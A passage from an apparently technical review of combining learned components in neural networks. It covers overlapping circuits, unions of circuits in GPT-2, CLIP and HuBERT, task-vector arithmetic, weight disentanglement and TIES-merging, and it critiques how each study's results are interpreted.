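| Heads and blocks | Relevance patching | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 26.8 | 30.7 |

For most tasks, removing a circuit of heads and blocks that EAP-IG found did more harm than removing a random set with the same number of heads and blocks. These circuits matter, but they aren't specific to one task.

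To find out which part of a circuit does the damage, the researchers split each pair of circuits, *A* and *B*, into three parts:

- the shared core, *A* ∩ *B*
- the task-only part, *A* ∖ *B*
- the partner-only part, *B* ∖ *A*

For this test, they kept only the heads and blocks that appeared in the circuits for all 1,000 prompts. They then removed each part separately and measured accuracy on task *A* and on the other tasks.

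Removing the shared core caused the largest drop on every task except addition. Removing a task-only part usually hurt the other tasks about as much as its own, or more, so most of these parts were not specific to their task. For Boolean logic, the name task and a question about colours, removing the task-only part did little more harm than removing a random set. But removing the addition-only part eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and only 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. A model can therefore have a distinct set of large components for one skill, though this seems to be uncommon among these tasks.

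### A reusable function or general machinery

The shared core seems to consist mostly of general-purpose components. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks share 17 components. Fourteen of these are feed-forward blocks, although such blocks make up only about 4% of the model's components. The other three are attention heads. One attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which usually means that a head is idle. Another attends to whatever the task is about, such as digits in addition and names in the name task, which could be a reusable but very broad function.

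Some of the overlap also comes from counting whole blocks as components. In Gemma 2 2B, each prompt's circuit can include up to 24 components, and on average at least 20 of them are feed-forward blocks. The model has only 26 such blocks, so two circuits will almost inevitably share most of them. The circuits for Boolean logic and the name task were identical in the Gemma models, but this is only weak evidence that the two tasks require the same computation.

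Circuits for different tasks overlap much less in their neurons than in their heads and blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit shares on average 26 of its 57 heads and blocks with another task's circuit, but only 51 of its 916 neurons. Two tasks can therefore use the same block but different neurons within it. The main exception was the circuits for science questions from the easy and hard halves of the same exam collection, which had an IoU of 0.35 to 0.56 over neurons.

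Merullo and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because they traced only attention heads and did not count feed-forward blocks. They also cite a circuit for comparing years in GPT-2 small that shares essentially no heads with the name circuit, so the 78% overlap they found is unlikely to consist only of heads that every task needs. But the evidence for a reusable function comes from their intervention on the inhibition heads, and it covers only the link between those heads and the mover heads. They did not remove the 25 shared heads and check whether the model could still do an unrelated task, as the later study does for its own circuits.

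Whole heads and blocks that circuits share are therefore best treated as general-purpose components unless an experiment shows otherwise. To claim that they perform a reusable function, a researcher should show that removing them harms the related tasks but not unrelated ones, or that changing them has the same effect in both related tasks.

Using neurons instead would make circuits more specific but harder to combine, because few neurons recur across prompts. With EAP-IG, the neurons that recur in at least half of a task's prompts make up a median of only 3.9% of a single prompt's circuit, compared with 88.6% for heads and blocks. Those neurons may also be the wrong ones to combine, since removing them on the name task left accuracy unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers repeated the test with features, which are directions in the model's activations that a second network has learned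 to pick out. Removing the features that recur across name prompts again did not hurt performance, while removing each prompt's own top features made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. A union built from the recurring parts would then include the features that encode the template but not those that select the name.

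For two-step arithmetic, edges used across many tasks could make up a good part of the 470 that the union shares with the composite circuit. Addition and subtraction share 286 of their top 1,000 edges with the task of continuing a number sequence. Wang, Hu and colleagues also have circuits for number sequences and least common multiples, so they could compare the composite circuit with a mismatched union of those two. If that union shared nearly as many edges with the composite circuit, the original overlap would be weak evidence of which two skills the composite task needs.

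## Merging classifier circuits for images and speech

Wang, Hu and colleagues compared the edges of a union with those of a composite circuit, but they did not run the union. Other researchers have run unions in pretrained models, mainly on classification tasks, where the model chooses from a fixed list of answers. Classification is easier than writing out a string or a proof step, because a union can be somewhat inaccurate and still rank the right answer first.

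### Two grammatical skills in one circuit

*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested retention, the weakest of the three claims, in GPT-2 small. The tasks cover six kinds of grammatical agreement. Two require a matching pronoun, as in "Many girls insulted themselves". The other four all require a noun to match the word before it, as in "this sketch" and not "this sketches". The model has to prefer the right form to the wrong one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

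Their search method, DiscoGP, masks weights and edges together and sets everything outside the mask to zero. It minimises

(mismatch between circuit and full model) + λ₁ · (how far the rest of the model is from guessing) + λ₂ · (share of weights and edges kept)

The middle term addresses completeness, which the string-editing search left out. It rewards masks whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task, which favours including backup components. It also favours including general-purpose components, since removing them would ruin any task.

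The resulting circuits contain 0.2% to 1.6% of the weights and 1.7% to 6.2% of the edges. Yu and colleagues joined them in pairs and tested each union on both of its source tasks. The filler is always zero, so the order of the two circuits doesn't matter.

| Union of circuits for | First task: own circuit → union | Second task: own circuit → union |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender, pronoun number | 99.0% → 94.0% | 100% → 98.0% |
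| Pronoun number, regular nouns | 100% → 86.3% | 94.7% → 99.7% |
| Pronoun number, irregular nouns | 100% → 80.3% | 95.3% → 100% |
| Regular nouns, irregular nouns | 94.7% → 93.7% | 95.3% → 93.0% |

Over all 15 pairs, a union scored an average of 3.5 points lower than the task's own circuit, compared with an average loss of 47 points for the string-editing unions. Part of the difference must come from the scoring, since errors that would spoil a whole string can leave a choice between two words unchanged. The GPT-2 circuits are also much smaller, so joining two of them restores fewer components that could interfere. All six tasks concern agreement, so the result may not extend to less similar skills.

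Even here, the pronoun circuit's score drops from 100% to 80.3%, which removes about two fifths of its advantage over guessing. Some scores rise, such as the score for regular nouns, from 94.7% to 99.7%. GPT-2 is nearly perfect on these tasks, so the added components may restore something useful that the search had removed.

The reported overlaps can't explain which unions worked, because they probably describe different circuits from those in the unions. The overlap figures are identical to those in an earlier version of the paper, *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024). The agreement circuits in that version kept about 3% of the weights, roughly twice as many as the largest agreement circuit in the later version.

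### From recognising one class to choosing between two

A union that distinguishes two kinds of image must do more than still perform its source tasks. *Seeing Through Circuits* tests this in CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the written description that fits it best. The researchers extracted circuits of edges for ten classes, including churches, parachutes and golf balls. Their filler was activations from a copy of each image in which an image-editing program had replaced the object with plausible background.

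They ran the search 20 times for each class, each time on a different sample of 128 images, and kept the circuits that correctly classified more than 80% of that class's images. For each pair of classes, they formed eight unions and tested them on images of both classes without further training.

This test is harder than the one the source circuits had to pass. The search for a church circuit used only images of churches, so a circuit that always output "church" would have scored 100%. On equal numbers of church and parachute images, it would score only 50%. CLIP makes the choice easier in one respect, because it compares every image with the same 1,000 descriptions, which puts all class scores on a common scale.

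The paper concludes that the unions can tell two classes apart, but it reports their accuracies only in a chart. Its baseline is a similarly sized random set of edges. A more demanding baseline would be the church circuit alone, tested on the same images. If that circuit already recognised parachutes, the union's success would not depend on adding the parachute circuit.

This is a real possibility, given the results of extracting circuits directly for pairs of classes. The researchers ran the search on an even mixture of two classes and checked whether each edge of the resulting circuit had also appeared in circuits for either class. For every pair, the largest group of edges had appeared in circuits for both classes.

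The comparison makes a close match likely because it counts an edge as belonging to a class if any of that class's runs found it. Circuits from different runs of the same class have an IoU of 0.6 to 0.8, and only 34.5% of edges recur in at least 90% of a class's runs. The pooled set of edges is therefore larger than the single circuits used in the unions. As with the mixtures of language tasks, no image in the mixture requires both skills.

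The paper interprets the unions' success as a sign that CLIP organises its computation into separable mechanisms. But if the largest group of edges is used for both classes, much of each union may support object recognition in general. Comparing the pair circuit for churches and parachutes with circuits for a third class, such as golf balls, could test this.

### Why the plain union of speech circuits fails

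An audit would have to combine far more than two circuits. In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) merged 39 circuits from HuBERT, a 12-layer transformer pretrained on recorded speech. Each circuit detects one phoneme, a distinct sound of the language. Fifteen are for English vowels and 24 for consonants. The study used 10,329 recordings of single syllables from 20 speakers. Each syllable has one consonant and one vowel, in either order, like "pa" or "ap".

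Wei and colleagues used DiscoGP to extract the circuits, each of which detects whether a particular phoneme is present. To turn two detectors into one classifier, they give each a confidence threshold. The classifier picks the phoneme whose detector exceeds its threshold by more, or "other" if neither does. For every pair of vowels, running the two circuits separately and comparing their answers worked substantially better than first merging their masks with a plain union.

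The researchers attribute this to density domination and interference. Density domination occurs when one circuit keeps many more weights than the other. Some phoneme circuits keep 2% to 3% of the weights and others 15% to 20%, so the union of a sparse circuit and a dense one consists mostly of the dense one and behaves like it. Interference can occur even when the densities match.

To correct for density, Wei and colleagues scale the masks. Let *dᵢ* be the share of entries that circuit *i* keeps in a given weight matrix. The target density *t* is the geometric mean over all N circuits,

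*t* = (*d*₁ · *d*₂ · … · *d*_N)^(1/N)

and the scale factor for circuit *i* is *t*/*dᵢ*, limited to the range from 0.05 to 5.

For example, suppose one circuit keeps 2% of a matrix and another keeps 18%. The geometric mean is √(0.02 × 0.18) = 0.06. The sparse circuit's mask is multiplied by 0.06/0.02 = 3 and the dense circuit's mask by 0.06/0.18 = 1/3. The sparse circuit's mask then has fewer but larger entries, and both masks have the same total, since 2% × 3 and 18% × 1/3 both equal 6%.

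After this correction, the merged circuit is no longer part of HuBERT, because a weight multiplied by 3 is not in the original model. The circuit could classify well and still be a poor guide to what HuBERT does.

It is also unclear how general density domination is, because the GPT-2 unions don't fit it. Yu and colleagues report that the circuit for pronoun number keeps 1.36% of the weights on average and the one for irregular nouns keeps 0.24%. If the denser circuit dominated, the union of the two should have preserved pronoun number and damaged the noun task. Instead, pronoun number fell to 80.3% and the noun task rose to 100%. Wei and colleagues do not test scaling on its own, so their results do not show how much scaling contributes.

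### Merging one matrix at a time

Wei and colleagues deal with interference by trial and error. They note that remedies devised for averaging the weights of fine-tuned models do not apply to masks of zeros and ones. Instead, they divide each circuit's mask into 193 pieces. Of these, 144 cover HuBERT's weight matrices and their bias terms, and 49 cover the edges, with one piece for each component that receives them. The algorithm then visits each piece in turn, from the model's input to its output:

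1. Replace the circuits' separate masks for this piece with their union.
2. Run each circuit and compute its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects.
3. Keep the union if every F1 score stays within 0.02 of the score before merging. Otherwise, restore the separate masks.

Suppose two vowel circuits start with F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.85. The algorithm accepts a shared piece only if the scores stay at or above 0.88 and 0.83. If the second score falls to 0.82, both circuits keep their own masks for that piece, even if the first score has not fallen. When the algorithm merges two vowel circuits, about 90% of the pieces pass this test, and the merged pair does about as well as the separate circuits.

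The procedure is greedy. It processes the pieces one at a time and never revises an earlier decision, so an early merge that seems harmless may prevent several later ones.

The paper does not specify which recordings the merging decisions were based on. It tunes the confidence thresholds on validation data and reports final results on test data. If the merging decisions also used the test data, the merged circuits' scores would be too favourable.

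### Combining fifteen vowels

With more than two circuits, the order of merging affects both accuracy and the amount of computation. The simplest schedule adds one vowel at a time and rechecks every vowel in the group after each change. For 15 vowels, this takes 2 + 3 + … + 15 = 119 evaluations for each piece of the mask. A balanced schedule, which merges single circuits into pairs, pairs into fours and so on, takes 59. The number of evaluations grows with *n*² for the first schedule and *n* log *n* for the second, where *n* is the number of circuits.

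The researchers record the merges in a tree, which gives the method its name. The original circuits are the leaves, and each branching point lists the pieces that the circuits below it can share. If two vowels can share a matrix but sharing fails when two more vowels join them, the first two keep their shared version instead of going back to separate masks.

A third schedule always merges the most similar groups first, where similarity is the share of pieces that two circuits can merge. The table gives accuracy at picking the correct vowel from all 15.

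| How the circuits are combined | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not merged | 82.3% |
| One vowel at a time | 77.9% |
| Balanced tree | 81.8% |
| Most similar first | 82.2% |

The balanced tree loses only half a point compared with separate circuits. Adding one vowel at a time loses more, possibly because small losses add up over repeated merges. The first circuit goes through 14 merges this way, whereas no circuit in the balanced tree goes through more than four. Choosing partners by similarity helps little, gaining just 0.4 points over the balanced tree.

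The full HuBERT model with a trained output layer gets 79.8% on test data, slightly less than the balanced tree. Wei and colleagues list 86.4% for the full model, which makes the merged circuits look worse by comparison, but that figure matches the model's accuracy on training data in a companion paper, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*.

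The companion paper also shows how much of a circuit's accuracy can come from the mask search. The researchers ran DiscoGP on a copy of HuBERT with random weights and a random output layer, and the resulting circuit still classified 77.3% of the test vowels correctly, compared with 89.2% for a circuit from the pretrained model. Pretraining clearly helps, as the researchers argue, but the search can also build a fairly good vowel classifier from random weights. An accurate phoneme circuit is therefore weak evidence of how HuBERT itself distinguishes phonemes.

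### Where the syllable is put together

The main result of *CircuitTree* is a system that transcribes whole syllables, getting 64.8% right with merged circuits and 66.0% with separate ones. Wei and colleagues present syllable transcription as a new capability because none of the 39 circuits can identify a syllable on its own.

A fixed template, rather than the merged circuits, combines the two sounds. The vowel and consonant circuits identify the sounds, and another DiscoGP circuit, the gate, determines whether the consonant or the vowel comes first. The template then puts the two answers in that order. For "ap", the template's inputs are "vowel first", "a" and "p", and its output is "ap".

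The researchers also merged vowels only with vowels and consonants only with consonants. A matched union for "ap" would join the circuits for "a" and "p", but the system contains no such union. The work therefore does not test whether circuits for the two skills can work together inside one network, which Sheng and Fu tested with proof steps.

Since the system places two answers side by side, one can estimate its accuracy without looking at any masks. The separate vowel circuits are right 82.3% of the time, and in the companion paper, a single circuit for all 24 consonants is right 79.4% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 65%, close to the measured 66.0%. The estimate is rough because it ignores the gate's mistakes and uses a different kind of consonant circuit. Multiplying accuracies gave a very poor estimate for two-step arithmetic in Pythia, where the second step needs the result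 of the first, whereas naming a consonant doesn't require knowing the vowel.

The loss from merging is also small by design, because the algorithm tests each shared piece on the source tasks and rejects any that does too much harm. It never optimises syllable accuracy directly, but a syllable is right whenever the gate, the vowel and the consonant are right, so protecting phoneme accuracy largely protects syllable accuracy. *CircuitTree* finds which pieces two circuits can share, and how much accuracy their union loses, by running the merged circuits, so it doesn't forecast either.

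The full model also has no behaviour on this task to predict, because HuBERT does not label syllables. The 66.0% that the paper calls a ceiling comes from the unmerged circuits with the same gate and template. The method is better understood as a way to build a classifier from parts of a pretrained network, and for that purpose it is useful that dozens of detectors can share most of their masks with little loss in performance.

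Only 30.3% of the pieces of the mask are common to all phonemes. The abstract's figure of 99.5% shared circuit components also includes pieces that only some phonemes have in common. Most phonemes therefore still run with a somewhat different mask, and the merged system is not a single circuit that performs every task.

Two circuits can also share a piece without having had any weights in common there before the merge. A piece counts as shared if both circuits still work with the union of their masks. If one circuit kept the first hundred weights of a matrix and the other kept the next hundred, the algorithm could merge them and count the matrix as shared. The 99.5% therefore measures how much the circuits can be merged and still work. It does not establish that HuBERT uses the same mechanisms for different phonemes.

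Mondorf and colleagues ran their string-editing unions in a trained transformer and used models compiled with Tracr only to check their search method. Wei and colleagues, contrasting that study with their own, wrongly describe its experiments as limited to toy Tracr models. Yu and colleagues made the same claim a year earlier, when they called their GPT-2 unions the first successful composition "in the wild". GPT-2 and HuBERT are still more realistic settings, but when a string-editing union gained a new ability, it did so inside a single circuit, without a gate or a template.

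## Adding and subtracting task vectors

Adding a task vector, *τ* = *θ*(fine-tuned) − *θ*(pretrained), can give a model a skill it lacked, whereas a mask can only select from the parts a model already has.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed combining such vectors by ordinary arithmetic:

*θ*(new) = *θ*(pretrained) + Σₜ *λτₜ*

The coefficient *λ* sets how far the weights move. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the pretrained model, 0.58 after fine-tuning on one task and 0.47 after fine-tuning on another. Its entries in the two task vectors are 0.08 and −0.03, so with *λ* = 0.4 the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.4 × (0.08 − 0.03) = 0.52. Adding a single task vector with *λ* = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model, and a negative coefficient moves the weights in the opposite direction. The models must have the same architecture, and in these experiments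 they also started from the same pretrained weights.

### Addition and negation

The main tests of addition used CLIP models fine-tuned separately on eight image datasets, including traffic signs, satellite images and handwritten digits. Adding the vectors for two tasks kept an average of 98.9% of the separate models' accuracy. Adding all eight kept 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for a single model trained on all eight datasets. Adding vectors from pairs of T5 language models that other people had fine-tuned and published kept 96.7%.

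Retention is therefore much better than for the string-editing unions. But Ilharco and colleagues chose *λ* for each combination by trying 21 values on held-out data, and the best value varied a lot. Researchers still have to run the merged model to find out how well it works.

Subtracting a task vector should remove a skill, much as subtracting a circuit should. In the largest CLIP model, this subtraction lowered average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general image dataset that served as a control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered target accuracy only to 60.9%.

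The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is higher when a model's predictions are worse, rose from 16.4 to 16.9. The increase was small partly because they scaled the vector by the largest *λ* that kept perplexity within 0.5 of its original value. In GPT-2 Small, the toxic share fell only from 3.7% to 2.5%.

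### Analogies

Analogies come closer to a forecast, because they produce a vector for a task from three other tasks, without training on the task itself. If A is to B as C is to D, then

*τ*(D) ≈ *τ*(C) + (*τ*(B) − *τ*(A))

In one experiment, T5 had to judge whether Yelp reviews were positive. One source vector came from training the model to classify Amazon reviews by sentiment, and two more came from training it on unlabelled text from Amazon and from Yelp. Subtracting the Amazon text vector from the Yelp text vector should leave the difference between the two sites' language. The analogy adds this difference to the Amazon sentiment vector. A second experiment swapped the two sites.

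| Target and model | Fine-tuned on the other site | Analogy | Fine-tuned on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, T5-small | 88.6% | 89.9% | 91.1% |
| Yelp, T5-base | 92.3% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| Yelp, T5-large | 95.0% | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| Amazon, T5-small | 87.9% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| Amazon, T5-base | 90.8% | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Amazon, T5-large | 94.8% | 95.2% | 95.5% |

The analogy helped in all six cases and closed between 20% and 79% of the gap to a model trained on labelled target reviews. But the gaps were at most 2.5 points, because a classifier trained on one site's reviews already works well on the other's. The researchers searched 121 pairs of coefficients, one of which reproduces the model in the first column, so the analogy was unlikely to do worse than that model.

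An experiment with sketches is more like a composite task, since it combines a drawing style with a set of objects. To recognise sketches of lions, for example, one adds the vectors for sketches of dogs and photos of lions, then subtracts the vector for photos of dogs. The experiment split 125 kinds of object into two halves. Across three CLIP models, the method raised accuracy on the target sketches by an average of 6.3 points over the pretrained model, but raised accuracy on target photos by only 0.5 points.

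The experiment lacks the most informative baseline, the vector for sketches of dogs alone. This baseline matters because learning to read sketches of dogs may already help with sketches of lions. Some indirect evidence suggests that the other two vectors contribute. When the researchers gave each vector its own coefficient, the best values averaged 0.32 for the two added vectors and 0.28 for the subtracted one, even though the search could have set any of them to zero.

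The most striking result comes from using vectors for queens, men and women to recognise kings, which raised the largest CLIP model's accuracy from 0% to 100%. However, the researchers had labelled every category "something", so that CLIP could not rely on what it had already learned about the word "king". The training behind all three vectors therefore taught the model to answer "something" for pictures of people, and the same answer counted as correct for kings, so the model did not have to distinguish kings from queens. The vector for queens alone might have done as well, but the result is compared only with the pretrained model.

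### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, attribute the success of task arithmetic to a property they call weight disentanglement. Write *f*(*x*; *θ*) for the network's output on input *x* with weights *θ*, *θ*₀ for the pretrained weights, and *Dᵢ* for the set of inputs that belong to task *i*. A network is weight-disentangled if *f*(*x*; *θ*₀ + Σₜ *αₜτₜ*) equals

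- *f*(*x*; *θ*₀ + *αᵢτᵢ*) when *x* is in *Dᵢ*
- *f*(*x*; *θ*₀) when *x* is in none of the tasks' sets

where *αₜ* is the coefficient for task *t*. Given a traffic sign, the merged model behaves as if one had added only the traffic-sign vector. Given an input from outside all the tasks, it behaves like the pretrained model. The definition assumes that the sets do not overlap. It also doesn't involve accuracy, so a network can be perfectly disentangled and still do badly on every task.

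To measure how far a network is from this ideal, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use the disentanglement error for a pair of tasks:

*ξ*(*α*₁, *α*₂) = *P*₁ + *P*₂

Here *Pₜ* is the share of task *t*'s inputs for which adding the other task's vector changes the predicted label. If the satellite vector changes 5% of the labels on traffic signs, and the traffic-sign vector changes 8% of the labels on satellite images, the error is 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13, out of a maximum of 2. In CLIP, the error is low near the pretrained weights and rises once the coefficients exceed 1, which fits the finding that the best coefficients are usually below 1.

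A low error very close to the pretrained weights means little, because the error is zero by definition when both coefficients are zero. A low error is informative only at coefficients large enough for the model to perform the tasks. The error also uses only inputs from the two tasks, so it measures the first condition in the definition but not the second.

### Why linearised models keep more and score less

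An earlier hypothesis was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the output changes almost linearly with them. To test it, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the pretrained weights:

*f*(*x*; *θ*₀ + *τ*) ≈ *f*(*x*; *θ*₀) + *τ* · ∇*f*(*x*; *θ*₀)

The gradient ∇*f* measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. If CLIP's fine-tuning were linear, this linearised model would perform about as well as the original, but it did much worse on single tasks. The table shows the results of adding all eight task vectors in ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models.

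| Method | Accuracy of merged model | Share of single-task accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| Linearised after fine-tuning | 57.1% | 81.9% |
| Fine-tuned in linearised form | 76.5% | 85.4% |

The formula suggests why linearised models are better disentangled. With two vectors, the change in output is *τ*₁ · ∇*f* + *τ*₂ · ∇*f*, so the effect of one vector doesn't depend on the other. The second vector can disturb the first task only if *τ*₂ · ∇*f* is nonzero on that task's inputs. In an ordinary network, the second vector's effect also depends on the first, which allows more interference.

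The linearised model in the middle row keeps a larger share of its single-task accuracy but is still less accurate after merging, because it discards the nonlinear part of what fine-tuning learned. Its figures imply a single-task accuracy of about 70%, compared with more than 90% for the ordinary models. Fine-tuning the linearised model directly recovers most of this loss and gives the most accurate merged model, but the model runs two to three times slower, and the advantage shrinks as models get larger. For the largest CLIP model, merged accuracy is 88.5% with linearised fine-tuning and 85.1% with ordinary fine-tuning.

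### Where disentanglement comes from

Pretraining seems essential. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 from random weights, the separate models averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but the merged model got 5.5%, about the same as before any training. How pretraining produces disentanglement is still an open question, as Favero acknowledges in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025).

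In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation called task-feature specialisation, in which different tasks rely on separate sets of internal features. A feature here is the activation that goes with one column of a weight matrix. They prove that a linearised model is disentangled for two tasks that share no features. They concede that real tasks often share features, in which case the proof doesn't apply.

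Specialisation also implies that columns for different tasks are at right angles. In a pretrained CLIP model, the angles between columns cluster tightly around 90°. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because the angle between two random lists of several hundred numbers is also usually within a few degrees of 90°. Networks with random weights therefore have nearly perpendicular columns too, yet task arithmetic fails in them. Liu and colleagues accept that perpendicular columns don't cause disentanglement and treat them only as a clue in effectively trained models.

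The same caution applies to task vectors. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks are close to perpendicular, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) says that adding them depends critically on this. Random vectors with millions of entries are also almost exactly perpendicular, so the exceptions are more informative. The vectors for two digit-reading tasks and a traffic-sign task were among the most similar, and many traffic signs contain numbers.

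Liu and colleagues also developed OrthoReg, a fine-tuning penalty that pushes the columns of each weight change towards unit length and right angles to each other. In the table below, the last column is the first divided by the second, which estimates how accurate the separate models were.

| Model and fine-tuning | Merged accuracy | Share of single-task accuracy kept | Implied single-task accuracy |
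|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, ordinary | 70.3% | 77.6% | about 91% |
| ViT-B/32, with OrthoReg | 73.4% | 93.9% | about 78% |
| ViT-L/14, ordinary | 84.1% | 89.2% | about 94% |
| ViT-L/14, with OrthoReg | 88.2% | 100.1% | about 88% |

OrthoReg improves the merged models, but much of the rise in the share of accuracy they keep comes from the separate models being weaker. A share of 100% means that the merged model has the same average accuracy as eight specialists that are each about six points worse than ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a near-total absence of interference, but the merged model and the specialists could make different mistakes and still have the same average accuracy.

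A written description can define any class in CLIP. Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024), in *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, studied image models that lack this flexibility and so need a separate output layer for each task. They trained these output layers first, with the rest of the network frozen, and then fine-tuned the rest. They tested the merged network on each task by attaching that task's output layer.

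| Pretraining of ViT-B/16 | Output layers only | With task vectors added | Best *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images, ImageNet-1k | 72.1% | 73.8% | 0.05 |
| Labelled images, ImageNet-21k | 80.7% | 81.7% | 0.05 |
| Filling in hidden parts of images (MAE) | 62.8% | 63.1% | 0.05 |
| Unlabelled images (DINO) | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0 |
| Images with captions (CLIP, LAION-2B) | 86.0% | 89.6% | 0.15 |

Hazimeh and colleagues found a region of low disentanglement error in every pretrained model and conclude that disentanglement is a general consequence of pretraining. But the best coefficients were tiny, and for DINO the best choice was to add no task vectors. So the low error partly reflects how little the weights can move before accuracy drops. They also point out that most of the accuracy comes from the output layers.

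### Overlaps and sign conflicts

If most of a task vector's entries are zero, the positions of the nonzero entries form a mask, and one can take unions and intersections of the masks for different tasks. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) kept only the largest 20% of each vector's entries and found that the models performed about as well as before. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) instead produces sparse vectors during fine-tuning.

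Unlike a task vector, a circuit mask keeps the model's own weights, so two masks can differ in which weights they keep but not in the values of those weights. Two task vectors can change the same weight in opposite directions, which Yadav and colleagues call a sign conflict. They found sign conflicts even between two trimmed vectors, and more as the number of models grew. Overlap alone makes such conflicts likely. If eleven vectors each kept a random 20% of the weights, about two thirds of all weights would appear in at least two of them.

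TIES-merging handles overlaps and conflicts in three steps:

1. Trim each task vector to its largest 20% of entries and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the trimmed entries and take the sign of the total.
3. Average the entries that have this sign, ignoring the zeros and the entries with the opposite sign.

The result is scaled by *λ* and added to the pretrained weights. Suppose three tasks have the entries 0.5, −0.2 and 0 for one weight. Plain averaging gives 0.1, while TIES-merging gives 0.5 before scaling. If only one task changes a weight, TIES-merging keeps that change at full size, much as a union of masks keeps a component that only one circuit contains. But when tasks change a weight in opposite directions, it discards the changes in one direction, like the −0.2 here.

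| Method | T5-large, seven tasks | CLIP ViT-L/14, eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 88.8% | 94.2% |
| One model trained on all tasks | 88.1% | 93.5% |
| Plain averaging | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Task arithmetic | 73.3% | 84.5% |
| TIES-merging | 76.9% | 86.0% |

TIES-merging performs better than task arithmetic here but still far worse than joint training. Further tests used eleven language tasks and a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of scaling factors. Leaving out the sign vote in step 2 lowered performance by 1.1 points, while counting the zeros in the average lowered it by 3.2, so diluting the average seems to do more harm than the sign conflicts that the vote resolves.

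However, the vote may often give the wrong sign. When Yadav and colleagues took the signs from a model trained jointly on all eleven tasks, the merged model's score rose from 66.4% to 72.0%, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1%. Separately trained vectors may therefore lack some of the information needed to combine them well, even when the goal is only to retain performance on the original tasks.

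### What disentanglement predicts for composite inputs

The definition of weight disentanglement covers inputs that belong to one task at a time. Suppose one task vector comes from fine-tuning on digit recognition and another from fine-tuning on satellite image classification, and a new task uses satellite images with a number printed on them, which are in neither training set. If these images count as outside both tasks, a perfectly disentangled model with both vectors added gives the same outputs on them as the pretrained model.

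Counting the images as part of both tasks doesn't help, because the definition forbids overlapping sets. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also write the property as a sum of separate functions, one for each task. If that version allowed overlaps, the network would add the two tasks' outputs. Adding them could work when the answers are independent, but not when one task takes the other's output as its input. For example, adding the scores for the reversed string D C B A to those for the echoed string A B C D D does not produce D D C B A.

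Task-feature specialisation gives a more hopeful prediction. A satellite image with a number on it might activate both the digit features and the satellite features, so both task vectors would affect the output. Liu and colleagues analyse only inputs from the tasks and expect other inputs to follow similar logic. Composite inputs could be an exception, since separate features don't guarantee that the model will behave like the pretrained model when an input uses both sets.

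Real models violate the condition about outside inputs. Fine-tuning ViT-B/32 on one of the eight image tasks lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 48.2% on average, though the largest CLIP model dropped only from 75.5% to 72.6%. A violation can also help. Yadav and colleagues merged T5-large models fine-tuned on seven language tasks and tested the result on six others. The pretrained model scored 27.6%, task arithmetic 32.3% and TIES-merging 40.4%. The six tasks were mostly question answering and sentence completion, which the merged tasks also included, so the gain shows transfer to similar tasks and not a combination of skills.

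The sketch analogy depends on such a violation. Sketches of lions belong to none of the three source tasks, so under perfect disentanglement the edited model would do no better on them than the pretrained model. Yet accuracy on sketches rose by 6.3 points. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) likewise defines the target of an analogy as an out-of-domain task. Stronger disentanglement should therefore help merged models keep their separate skills, but it could weaken the effects outside the source tasks that analogies need. The addition and negation benchmarks would not detect this loss, because they test only the original tasks and a control.

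*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) gives another reason not to expect addition alone to produce composite skills. Under standard assumptions, a task vector approximates a gradient step, which is a small change to the weights in the direction that most reduces the task's loss. Adding two such steps equals one step that reduces the sum of the two losses. Adding task vectors therefore resembles training briefly on a mixture of the two tasks, in which no example requires both skills.

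## Merged models on tasks that need two skills at once

A merged model may keep two skills without being able to use them together. Most merging benchmarks cannot detect this, because they test each source task on its own. A few studies use test items that need both skills. Failing such an item is evidence that the model cannot combine the skills only if it still has each one separately.

### Losing skills to interference

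Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MergeVLA*, report an extreme case of lost skills. They merged four versions of OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each version specialised in one suite of simulated tasks, and separately they succeeded 76.5% of the time on average. The success rate fell to 44.2% when the researchers merged only the vision components, and to 0% on all four suites when they merged everything, including the language-model body.

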